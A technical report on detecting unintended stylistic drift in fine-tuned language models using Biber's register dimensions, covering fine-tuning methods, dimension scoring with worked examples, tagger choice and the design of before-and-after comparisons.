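# Detecting unintended changes of style after narrow fine-tuning with register analysis

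## What is register, and when is a change in it unintended?

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation, news or fiction. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, describe a register by counting its common features, such as pronouns, nouns, questions and past-tense verbs. The same counts work on text from a language model, where they may help detect unintended changes in style. Developers often train a working model further to improve one property, such as how warmly it addresses people. This training can also change features of its writing that nobody asked to change, such as its tone, the way it tells a story or the order in which it sets out an argument.

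### Register, genre and style

Suppose a town closes a bridge. Someone tells a friend, "You know the bridge by the station? They've shut it! I had to go all the way round this morning, and I was late again." The local paper reports, "The council closed Mill Road bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks, a spokesperson said." Both versions are 25 words long, but the first has four nouns and three first- or second-person pronouns, while the second has eleven nouns (counting each part of a name) and none of those pronouns.

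Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style* (second edition, 2019), explain differences like these by function. Two friends talking are both present and can answer each other, so "I", "you" and questions are useful to them. A reporter addresses nobody in particular and normally has no reason to mention their own life, so has less use for these features. On this account, the language follows from the situation.

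Very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but at different rates. A register feature is a countable item of grammar, vocabulary or layout whose frequency differs between registers. Analysts usually give it as a rate per 1,000 words, which for nouns is 160 in conversation and 440 in news. Fifty words are too few to establish such a rate, so Biber and Conrad insist on a representative sample of texts. Biber's multi-dimensional analysis combines features that rise and fall together into register dimensions, six in its classic form, but everything in this section also applies to single features.

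Biber and Conrad use "genre" to refer to the conventions for building a complete text, such as the headline of a newspaper story or the greeting and signature of a letter. Readers expect these features, but each may occur only once, in a fixed place, so a count of pervasive features will mostly miss them.

Style, in the same scheme, covers features that are as pervasive as those of register but come from taste. For example, two reporters on the same paper write for the same readers, but one of them likes short sentences. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) give the older linguistic definition of style as the language habits of a person or group, and point out that computer scientists use the word far more loosely. Much of the research on "style transfer" deals with formality, which is closer to register, or with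 positive and negative sentiment, which is arguably content.

Register and style are hard to separate in a language model. If a model answers the same question before and after training, the situation has not changed, so a change in how often it uses pronouns is, strictly speaking, a change of style. But the new style may well be typical of another register, as when the model starts writing to a stranger the way people write to a friend. This report therefore calls the change "stylistic drift" and treats register features as one way to measure it.

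### How developers fine-tune a model

Given a series of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. This choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce many different replies, some more likely than others.

A base model has been trained only on large amounts of existing text, and it continues whatever it is given. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Instruction tuning is the further training that teaches a model to answer questions this way. Narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on data or a reward aimed at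 one property, can start from either kind of model, and the result should be compared with the model it started from. If a chatbot was instruction-tuned and then trained to be warmer, comparing it with its base model would mix the effects of the two kinds of training.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to give each answer a higher probability, token by token. The loss is the same as in the original training, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.1, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165 (*The Craft of Post-Training*, 2026). Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. Every token of the answer contributes to the loss, including tokens unrelated to the property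 the developer wants to teach. If examples chosen for their warmth are also chatty, they train the model to be chatty too.

**Reinforcement learning** doesn't require example answers. The model writes its own replies, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. For mathematics or code, it can come from a program that checks the result. A reward based only on correct answers does not depend on how the working is written.

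The trouble with a reward is that a model can go too far in pursuit of it, to the point where it performs worse on everything else. Developers call this over-optimization, and the **KL penalty** is the classic guard against it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, writes the objective as the expected reward minus a multiple of that divergence:

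$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, usually the starting model. To estimate the divergence, the training software samples replies from $\pi$ and, for each one, takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then averages the results. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

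The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference finds two replies equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, that reply becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. Two replies with the same reward keep the same relative odds, even if their prose is very different. In the ideal case, then, a stylistic feature changes only if it goes together with reward somewhere among the replies the model might give. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so this may not hold in practice.

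The KL penalty also grows with any departure from the reference, including the one the developer wants, and it doesn't specify which features should stay the same. Some training recipes don't include it. Lambert describes a small fixed $\beta$ as common practice, but many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and by 2026 the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had dropped it too.

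**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, reaches for the same objective without a reward model and without the loop of writing and scoring. Its data are pairs of replies to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, derives the loss for a pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

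The subscripts mark the chosen and the rejected reply, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's, measured relative to the reference, and it falls as that ratio grows. For example, training could double the chosen reply's probability and halve the rejected one's, or it could halve the chosen reply's and cut the rejected one's to an eighth. Both changes increase the ratio fourfold, so they give the same loss. In the second case, both replies have become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to text that appears nowhere in the data.

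**Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, determines which of the model's numbers training can change, and developers can combine it with any of the methods above. A model's knowledge sits in large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while LoRA freezes them and adds a small correction to each matrix it covers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes this as $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has nearly 16.8 million entries, a rank 8 correction needs 65,536. *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Because the original weights don't change, switching off the correction restores the starting model exactly, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after training. A small correction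 can still change the prose a great deal, because it affects every token the model writes.

### Drift as a difference between distributions

One reply from each model would be poor evidence of change, since the starting model would itself write something different on a second try. The comparison has to be between two whole distributions of replies. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, supply a formal version that carries over to style. Take a set of prompts, the starting model $M$ and the fine-tuned model $M'$. Choose a function $B$ that gives each reply a score. Running all the prompts through $M$ produces one distribution of scores, $P_B^{M}$, and running them through $M'$ produces another. The behaviour has changed if

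$$\mathcal{D}\big(P_B^{M},\, P_B^{M'}\big) > \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between distributions and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets. Richter and colleagues have behaviours such as toxicity in mind and scores between 0 and 1. With a rescaled rate of second-person pronouns as $B$, or any other register feature, the same inequality defines stylistic drift, provided that the training caused the change and was not meant to.

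A distance between distributions can detect changes that a difference between two averages misses. For example, a model might use "you" about 20 times per 1,000 words in every reply before training, then 40 times per 1,000 words in half its replies and never in the other half after training. The average is the same, but any regular user would notice the change. Richter and colleagues' distance detects such cases. It uses the function of the scores, within a family of small neural networks, whose average differs most between the two models.

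Both models have to be given the same prompts because a prompt sets a situation, and register depends on the situation. A model that gets more requests for bedtime stories this month will produce more past-tense verbs even if the model itself hasn't changed. Drift is also always relative to a set of prompts, since a model's register may stay the same on factual questions but change considerably on requests for fiction.

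### What a target entails, what comes with it, and what nobody wanted

A hospital might run an assistant that answers questions about medicines and, because patients find it cold, have it fine-tuned for warmth. Warmth is then the target property. If the replies afterwards contain more "you" and "your", the hospital has in effect asked for that too, because it is difficult to be warm to someone without addressing them. But warmth does not always require much direct address, since a good letter of condolence can contain little of it. A modest rise in "you" may therefore be part of the warmth the hospital asked for, even if a tripling is not.

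Suppose the replies also have shorter sentences and more contractions. These often accompany the target, a warm tone, but a reply can be warm without them, and the hospital never mentioned them. It may like them, dislike them or not care.

Then someone notices that "you must not drink alcohol with this" has turned into "you might want to go easy on the wine". In register terms, necessity modals such as "must" have become rarer and possibility modals such as "might" more frequent. This goes against the hospital's wish for clear warnings, whether or not anyone wrote that wish down.

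The counts alone don't determine any of these labels. If the same fine-tuned model were meant for a companion app whose brief is a friend who never lectures, the loss of "must" would be part of the target. If the hospital's brief changed from "warmer" to "warmer, and otherwise as before", the contractions would go from an acceptable side effect to a violation of the brief. Collateral change, a change that the training causes in a property it was not meant to alter, is therefore undefined until someone states what the training was meant to alter. It helps to state this beforehand, because a developer who has seen the result can call almost anything intended.

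The tolerance $\epsilon$ depends on the same decision. Richter and colleagues describe a company that keeps improving its own model and wants to hear only about drastic shifts in unrelated areas. They contrast it with a regulator that must check whether a deployed model still behaves as it did when certified. The regulator may want no change at all. A change can also be unintended without being "unexpected", the term used in the title of *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). The hospital's engineers, for example, might have predicted the softer warnings and still not have wanted them.

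The usual checks on a fine-tuned model can miss changes in register. Accuracy benchmarks typically grade whether an answer is right, so a blunt correct answer and a rambling one get equal marks. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how it writes its own. A single average over a whole corpus can also hide opposite changes in different constructions, which is part of why Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, call such figures vague.

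## How is a text scored on a register dimension?

The linguist Douglas Biber set out multi-dimensional analysis, a method that turns counts of 67 features into a handful of scores, in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Software counts the register features in a text, compares each feature's rate with its average in a reference corpus, and adds up the differences for features that usually occur together. The sum is the text's dimension score. Biber first identified which features occur together through a statistical analysis of a large and varied corpus.

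### How Biber found the dimensions

The corpus covered 23 registers of English, ranging from official documents and romance fiction to telephone calls. Fifteen written registers came from the LOB (Lancaster-Oslo-Bergen) Corpus and six spoken ones from the London–Lund Corpus (Biber and Egbert, 2024, *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*). Neither collection had any letters, so Biber added personal and professional ones, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*.

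Biber then used a computer to count 67 features in every text. Most are points of grammar, such as past-tense verbs, passives and relative clauses. Others are word lists, such as "private verbs", which describe what goes on in someone's mind ("think", "know", "hope"). Biber converted the counts to rates per 1,000 words, except for average word length and the type/token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

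The next step begins with correlations. Texts with many contractions also tend to have many uses of "you", and few nouns. Factor analysis accounts for a large set of such correlations with a small number of underlying variables, called factors. It models the standardized rate of feature $j$ in a text as

$$z_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \lambda_{j2}F_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jm}F_m + e_j$$

where $F_1$ to $F_m$ are the text's positions on the factors and $e_j$ is the part of the rate that they leave unexplained. Each $\lambda$ is a loading, a measure of how closely the feature follows that factor. In the 1988 loadings, which Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, reprint, contractions have 0.90 on the first factor and nouns have −0.80. If the factors were uncorrelated and these two features shared only the first one, the model would predict a correlation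 of 0.90 × −0.80 = −0.72 between them.

In *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, a personal history of the method, Biber credits a 1960 study by Carroll as a precedent. Carroll counted 39 variables in 150 passages of 300 words, probably by hand, and ran a factor analysis on an early computer.

Every feature has some loading on every factor, but most loadings are close to zero. Analysts usually keep only those above 0.35 or below −0.35, the default threshold in the CMU TextStat software guide. A threshold leaves each dimension with a short list of features, according to the manual for *Package {mda.biber}*. When a feature passed the threshold on two factors, Biber counted it only on the one where its loading was larger. For example, present-tense verbs are rare in narrative, but they count towards Dimension 1 and not against Dimension 2. Biber tentatively proposed a seventh factor, defined only by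 the verbs "seem" and "appear", but most later work uses six.

Statistics can identify which features occur together, but not why. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve related purposes, and looked for a purpose that fit each group. On the first factor, nouns, prepositions, adjectives before nouns and long words all help pack information into a text. Contractions, "I", "you" and questions suit live conversation, which leaves no time to edit.

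Comparing the average scores of different registers helps check such a reading. On Dimension 1, face-to-face conversations average about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction just under 0 and academic prose about −15. Register accounts for 84.3% of the variance in these scores. Personal letters score far higher than broadcasts, though letters are written and broadcasts are spoken, so the dimension doesn't simply separate speech from writing.

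### The six dimensions

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Private verbs, contractions, "I" and "you", present tense, questions, hedges, possibility modals | Nouns, prepositions, long words, varied vocabulary, attributive adjectives |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns, perfect aspect ("had left"), public verbs ("said", "replied") | None |
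| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations ("treatment"), paired phrases ("safe and effective") | Adverbs of time and place, other adverbs |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "must" and "should", "if", suasive verbs ("recommend", "insist") | None |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, conjuncts ("however", "therefore"), participial clauses, subordinators such as "whereas" | None |
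| 6. On-line informational elaboration | "That" clauses after verbs and adjectives, relative clauses with "that", demonstratives ("this tablet") | None |

The features in the table come from *Conversation and speech in American English*, a textbook case study that reapplies Biber's scheme and lists further features for several dimensions.

Only Dimensions 1 and 3 include features that lower the score. On the other four, a low score just means that the listed features are scarce. Fiction of all kinds scores high on Dimension 2. Broadcasts score low because broadcasters describe what is happening now, and academic prose scores low because academics are building an argument.

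Dimension 3 depends on how much the reader has to know already. "The pharmacist who filled your prescription" identifies someone in full, but "ask over there tomorrow" makes sense only to a person who knows where and when the speaker is talking. Dimension 4 covers the speaker's view of what should happen and attempts to bring it about, so it includes much of the language of advice. Dimension 5 picks out technical and formal prose. Dimension 6 reflects how people add information while speaking, when they can't go back and tighten a sentence, which is what "on-line" means in its name. In the American texts of the case study, public speech has the highest average on this dimension (1.23) and conversation the lowest (−1.19).

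These labels are interpretations, and they don't always fit. The same case study unexpectedly found conversation slightly more "abstract" than public speech. Dimension 3 is particularly troublesome because researchers don't always agree on which pole is positive. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) lists situation-dependent reference as the positive pole. The case study gives academic prose a positive score, which is explained by its relative clauses and nominalizations, but then describes it as context-dependent, the opposite of what those features indicate. It is safer to check which features raise a score than to rely on the name of the pole.

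### Calculating a score

For each feature, the analyst takes the rate $f$ in the text, subtracts the mean rate $\mu$ in the reference corpus and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that rate across the corpus:

$$z = \frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A $z$ of 1 means that the text's rate is one standard deviation above the average. The dimension score adds the $z$ values of the positive features and subtracts those of the negative features:

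$$D = \sum_{\text{positive}} z \;-\; \sum_{\text{negative}} z$$

Subtracting a negative number raises the total, so a text with unusually few nouns gains on Dimension 1.

Suppose the hospital's medicines assistant writes a 500-word answer to the same question before and after being tuned for warmth. The rates below are invented, but the published means and SDs come from the case study, which used 31 conversations, 14 speeches and 80 academic texts, all American. They aren't Biber's 1988 values, so the scores are illustrative and can't be compared with scores on the 1988 scale.

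| Feature (per 1,000 words) | Mean (SD) | Before: rate, z | After: rate, z | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | 8.69 (12.54) | 10, 0.10 | 30, 1.70 | +1.6 |
| Contractions | 11.04 (15.72) | 2, −0.58 | 20, 0.57 | +1.1 |
| Present-tense verbs | 41.86 (20.53) | 50, 0.40 | 60, 0.88 | +0.5 |
| Private verbs | 13.08 (8.50) | 6, −0.83 | 14, 0.11 | +0.9 |
| Possibility modals | 5.11 (2.62) | 8, 1.10 | 14, 3.39 | +2.3 |
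| Emphatics ("really", "just") | 5.20 (3.89) | 2, −0.82 | 6, 0.21 | +1.0 |
| Wh-questions | 0.78 (1.11) | 0, −0.70 | 2, 1.10 | +1.8 |
| Nouns (subtracted) | 209.61 (71.20) | 260, 0.71 | 220, 0.15 | +0.6 |
| Prepositions (subtracted) | 95.02 (31.70) | 110, 0.47 | 96, 0.03 | +0.4 |
| Attributive adjectives (subtracted) | 49.05 (26.26) | 60, 0.42 | 48, −0.04 | +0.5 |

Before tuning, the seven positive features add up to −1.33 and the three negative ones to 1.60, so together they contribute −1.33 − 1.60 = −2.93. After tuning, they contribute 7.96 − 0.14 = 7.82. If the other 18 features of Dimension 1 contribute a constant −5.0, the score rises from −7.9 to 2.8. In this corpus, academic prose averages −9.2 and public speech 14.6, so the answer has moved from near academic prose almost halfway to public speech.

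Some of that movement comes from very little text. The tuned answer contains one wh-question, perhaps "How are you feeling today?", which adds 1.8 points, while losing 20 nouns adds only 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare features a large effect, and each occurrence in a 500-word text counts as two because rates are per 1,000 words. A clause such as "what I mean" in "you know what I mean" is rarer still, with an SD of 0.60, so a single one would add 3.3 points. One answer is therefore far too little to establish drift on Dimension 1. Over several hundred pairs of answers, such chance differences mostly average out.

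A dimension score can also hide a change that matters. Suppose the warmer answer has one "must" or "should" instead of three. On the case study's figures, this lowers the score on Dimension 4 (persuasion) by 3.1 points. But the warmer answer may also have two more sentences with "if", which add 2.1 points, and one more use of "recommend", which adds 1.9. The score then rises by 0.9 overall, even though two of the three firm instructions are gone. A developer who cares about clear warnings should also check the rate of necessity modals directly.

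The reference corpus determines where zero is and how large one point is. Conversation averages about 29 in the case study and about 35 in Biber's 1988 analysis, while academic prose averages about −9 and −15, respectively. These differences between the two analyses also reflect their different texts and counting rules. Any fixed set of means and SDs works for comparing two models, as long as both are scored with the same set. The means cancel out of the difference, since each feature's effect is its change in rate divided by $\sigma$.

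Users who want a reference larger than 125 texts could use the table described in R Documentation's *Biber's (1988) register features for the British National Corpus*, which gives feature rates for every text in that corpus. The table omits two of Biber's features, both from Dimension 1, because automatic methods could not identify them accurately enough. These are a dropped "that", as in "I think it's funny", and "and" between clauses.

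Score changes aren't directly comparable across dimensions. Dimension 1 adds up 28 features and Dimension 6 only four, so a three-point change would be modest on Dimension 1 but large on Dimension 6. A better measure of drift is an effect size, which is the change in the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the starting model's scores on the same prompts.

Nieth and colleagues multiply each feature by its 1988 loading before adding, whereas the classic formula gives every selected feature the same weight. In the example above, weighting shrinks the change from 10.7 points to about 7.5. The share due to possibility modals, whose loading is only 0.50, falls from 21% to 15%, and the share due to second-person pronouns rises from 15% to 18%. Weighting makes the score depend less on features that are loosely tied to the dimension, several of which are also rare and noisy. The direction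 of a large change will usually be the same either way, but only equally weighted scores are comparable with most published ones, such as Biber's 35 for conversation.

### The 1988 dimensions or new ones

Developers can use Biber's 1988 dimensions or run a new factor analysis on their own texts. With the 1988 dimensions, they can score even a small set of replies, interpret the scores by each dimension's communicative function, and compare them with a long record of earlier results. But the written texts Biber used are British, date mostly from 1961, and include no web forum posts or chatbot replies.

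New dimensions may suit chatbot replies better, but deriving them takes much more text. CMU TextStat's rule of thumb is five texts for every feature, or 335 texts for all 67. The demonstration in *Biber analyzer*, part of the documentation for the free Python program pybiber, uses about half that number, with 170 student papers, ten from each of 17 disciplines. The program first dropped gerunds and one type of relative clause because they hardly correlated with anything else. It then found at least ten factors that met the usual minimum for keeping one, of which the demonstration kept three. Another analyst could reasonably have kept four or five and obtained somewhat different dimensions.

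To detect drift, a developer should derive the dimensions once, from an outside corpus or from the starting model's replies, then freeze the features, means and SDs and use them to score both the starting model and the tuned one. Running a separate factor analysis on each model's replies would put the two sets of scores on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

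New dimensions may also be harder to interpret. *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a related technique, principal component analysis, to a corpus of web registers. The contrast between involved and informational text appeared as the second component. The first grouped short stories, speeches and interviews with some opinion writing, and so mixed narrative with personal stance. The study recorded only whether each feature was present, so measuring rates might have come closer to Biber's result.

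The best argument for relying on at least two of the 1988 dimensions is that they recur across studies. Biber and Egbert report that nearly every multi-dimensional study finds an "oral" versus "literate" dimension, usually as its first and strongest factor. Verbs, pronouns, adverbs and dependent clauses mark the oral end, and nouns and the words that modify them mark the literate end. The same contrast appears in studies of speech alone, such as Friginal's work on call centres, and of writing alone, such as Goźdź-Roszkowski's on legal English. It is therefore not limited to corpora that mix conversations with academic articles, where it would be expected. A narrative dimension, with past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns at one end, recurs almost as reliably. Biber and Egbert cite both patterns in Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech, and call them candidates for universals.

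These studies aren't fully independent, since they share a method and their lists of features overlap. Their first dimensions also differ in some details. Past-tense verbs, for example, belong to the literate end in Gray's analysis of research articles but aren't part of the dimension in the 1988 analysis. Still, the corpora are different enough that the shared method probably doesn't explain all of the resemblance. The evidence for the other four dimensions is weaker, and Biber and Egbert describe some dimensions as specific to English or to one kind of text. We can therefore interpret a shift on Dimension 1 more confidently than a shift on Dimension 6.

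### From registers to one writer's style

Biber designed the dimensions to compare registers, but studying a fine-tuned model is more like studying a writer whose style has changed. Linguists argued over a similar use in the 1990s. In 1994, Greg Watson applied multi-dimensional analysis to the prose of one Australian novelist, Mudrooroo Nyoongah. Biber published a reply in 1995 on the role of computational, statistical and interpretive techniques in such work.

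To study style, Biber ran a new factor analysis on 185 novels in 2008 instead of reusing the 1988 dimensions. Egbert's 2012 study added ten works by each of ten nineteenth-century authors. Both analyses found an oral–literate dimension, a narrative dimension, and a dimension that contrasts concrete action with abstract description. The third has no direct counterpart elsewhere.

Scores differed between novels, even though novels share a register. *A Room with a View* scored nearly as oral as *The House at Pooh Corner*, and the most informational novel was a children's book, *Tarka the Otter*. Scores on the oral and narrative dimensions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.19, so a novelist can vary one largely independently of the other.

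This is encouraging for the study of drift, because dimension scores can detect differences of style within a single register. But these differences are smaller than those between registers. In the 1988 analysis, the main types of fiction all lie within about ten points of each other on Dimension 1, while the full range, from official documents to telephone calls, is over 50 points. A shift of four points might seem small on the full scale and still be large for a model that answers medical questions, which is another reason to measure it against the spread of the starting model's own replies.

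The same feature can also mean something different within one register. In the novels Egbert studied, "you" occurred with dialogue and was part of the dimension that separates dialogue from narration. If a model starts to use "you" more often in its stories, the stories may simply contain more dialogue, but they would score as more involved on the 1988 Dimension 1. A developer can distinguish more dialogue from a more involved style by scoring dialogue and narration separately.

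### Choosing a tagger

All these rates depend on a tagger, a program that labels each word with its part of speech, and on further rules that find the constructions. This is difficult because the same word can count toward different features. In "I know that", the word "that" is a demonstrative pronoun and raises Dimension 1, while in "that pill" and "the pill that she took" it belongs to two separate features of Dimension 6.

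Biber's tagger is not freely available. The 1988 book describes its rules in detail, but *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, which presents an open alternative, argues that proprietary software is still a barrier to reproducing published results. Nini's Multidimensional Analysis Tagger (MAT) builds on the Stanford Tagger to replicate Biber's scheme and places texts on the 1988 dimensions. Lancaster University recommends using MAT's output with the university's scoring tool, but advises that full comparability with the 1988 dimensions would require Biber's tagger.

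MAT and pybiber are the usual choices for text from language models. Milička and colleagues use MAT, while Nieth and colleagues use pybiber, which runs on the language-processing library spaCy. Pybiber counts all 67 features and can project texts onto the 1988 dimensions. In its demonstration, processing the 170 student papers took about 50 seconds, not including the counting. It measures vocabulary with a moving average of the type/token ratio, so its values are not interchangeable with ratios that other tools compute differently.

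Alkiek and colleagues offer two tools. BiberPlus parses text with spaCy and applies hand-written rules for 96 features, including Biber's 67. It is 2.2 times as fast as MAT. Neurobiber is a neural network that they trained to imitate BiberPlus. On a graphics processor, it tags about 117,000 tokens a second, 56 times as fast as MAT on an ordinary processor. They estimate that Neurobiber could tag the 1.1 trillion tokens of a large web crawl in two weeks on eight graphics processors, while eight copies of MAT would need two years.

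Neurobiber's reported F1 score, averaged over features, is 0.97 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a tool's labels that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds. But the test treats BiberPlus's labels as correct, so Neurobiber is also marked correct when it repeats a BiberPlus error.

Neurobiber has a more serious drawback for detecting drift, because it reports only whether a feature is present in a stretch of text. If a model goes from one "you" in every 100 tokens to five, Neurobiber's output for that feature stays the same. Calculating the classic dimension score also requires a rate for each feature. A tool that gives full counts, such as MAT, pybiber or BiberPlus, is the better choice. Speed hardly matters here, because a thousand 500-word replies from each of two models come to about a million words, which even MAT could tag in under ten minutes at the speeds Alkiek and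 colleagues measured.

Every tagger makes mistakes, and some come from how the features are defined. Le Foll, in *Linguistic Features*, notes gaps in Biber's list of place adverbials, for example. The case study of American English accepts some false matches on the assumption that they are spread evenly across its texts. Such errors do little harm to a comparison of two models if they affect both equally. They may not do so when one model writes full sentences and the other has become chatty, because fragments and dropped words are harder to parse. A developer can check by reading a sample of tagged sentences from each model. Both sets of replies should at least go through the same version of the same tagger. Nieth and colleagues used spaCy to retag a corpus of conversations that already had part-of-speech labels, so that it would match the rest of their data.

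### Short replies, lists and markdown

Nieth and colleagues treat the 67 features as stable from 400 tokens, and they cut all human and model texts to between 400 and 440 tokens. Carroll's 1960 passages had 300 words. Even at 400 tokens, only the common features can be stable. Clauses like "what I mean" would occur about once in every five or six texts at the case study's average rate. Common features also vary by chance. A model that uses "you" ten times per 1,000 words will produce about five in a 500-word reply, give or take two or more.

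Many chatbot replies are shorter than 400 tokens. Joining replies to similar prompts into longer texts before scoring gives steadier rates, but it hides differences between individual replies, such as when a model has become very chatty half the time. For very short texts, BiberPlus has a mode that records the share of 100-token chunks in which a feature occurs. Like Neurobiber, and for the same reason, this mode suits rare features better than common ones.

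Fine-tuning often changes the length of replies, and this can look like a change of register. Milička and colleagues split human texts in two and found that the second part scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 on average, which means it was more informational. A model that writes longer replies after fine-tuning might shift in the same way, even if it writes any given paragraph as it did before. Comparing only the first 400 tokens of replies from before and after fine-tuning removes most of this effect.

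Layout is a bigger problem, because the 1988 feature set leaves out bullet points, headings, bold type and emoji, yet layout affects the features it does include. An assistant might list "Side effects: nausea, dizziness, dry mouth", which has five nouns and no verb. It might instead write "You may feel sick or dizzy, and your mouth may feel dry", which has one noun, two second-person pronouns and two possibility modals. The medical content is much the same, but the second version would score far higher on Dimension 1. A tuned model that only stops using bullet points may therefore appear, from its dimension scores, to have become more involved.

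Cleaning the text only partly solves this problem. Nieth and colleagues replace line breaks and indentation with single spaces, and for one online corpus they drop texts with an unusually high ratio of punctuation to words. Removing markdown symbols in this way stops a tagger from treating asterisks as words, but it can run list items together into one long, verbless sentence. A developer should therefore count bullets, headings and bold phrases per 1,000 words before cleaning, and treat them as separate register features. Scoring paragraphs separately from lists shows whether the prose has changed.

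## How can a change be traced to the fine-tuning?

Suppose the medicines assistant scores six points higher on Dimension 1 after the hospital tunes it for warmth. The warm examples may have caused the increase, but so may fine-tuning of any kind, a different software setting, an unusual training run or shorter replies. A before-and-after comparison can separate these explanations if the developer plans for each one. The same design works for dimension scores and single register features.

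### Designing the comparison

The prompts should cover several registers. The hospital will want questions about medicines, but also requests for appointment letters, news summaries, bedtime stories and small talk. If it tests only medicine questions, it may conclude that nothing else has changed without having checked. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas and tracked 101 register features individually, but only on the dilemmas used in training, so their register results don't show whether the model's letters or stories changed too.

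Some prompts should be far from the training data, because training runs that look identical on familiar data can differ widely there. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six runs of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection.

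Someone should read a sample of the replies to prompts far from the fine-tuning task before scoring them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks with one-letter or one-word answers. Some of the models then gave the same kind of answer to questions about dangerous activities, and an automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The models had lost the ability to write a proper reply rather than their caution. Register scores would be just as misleading, because the rate of a linguistic feature is meaningless in a one-letter reply.

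The original and fine-tuned models need the same prompts, system prompt and decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. In one check, the share of a model's answers that missed the requested format was 1.1%, down from 24%. A software default had silently switched off the model's written reasoning. Anyone comparing the two figures could have wrongly credited the improvement to training.

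Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature (the setting for how random the choice of tokens is) to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between prompts, which extra samples don't reduce. The developer should use the settings that users will get.

Each model should answer each prompt several times. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparisons of this kind, points out that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. With a single reply per prompt, a developer can easily mistake this noise for drift, or miss real drift because of it. The variance of a model's average score over $n$ prompts with $K$ replies each is

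$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{replies}}$ is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. Extra replies shrink only the second term. In an example of Miller's with right-or-wrong answers, two replies per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. Beyond a handful of replies, more prompts are a better use of money.

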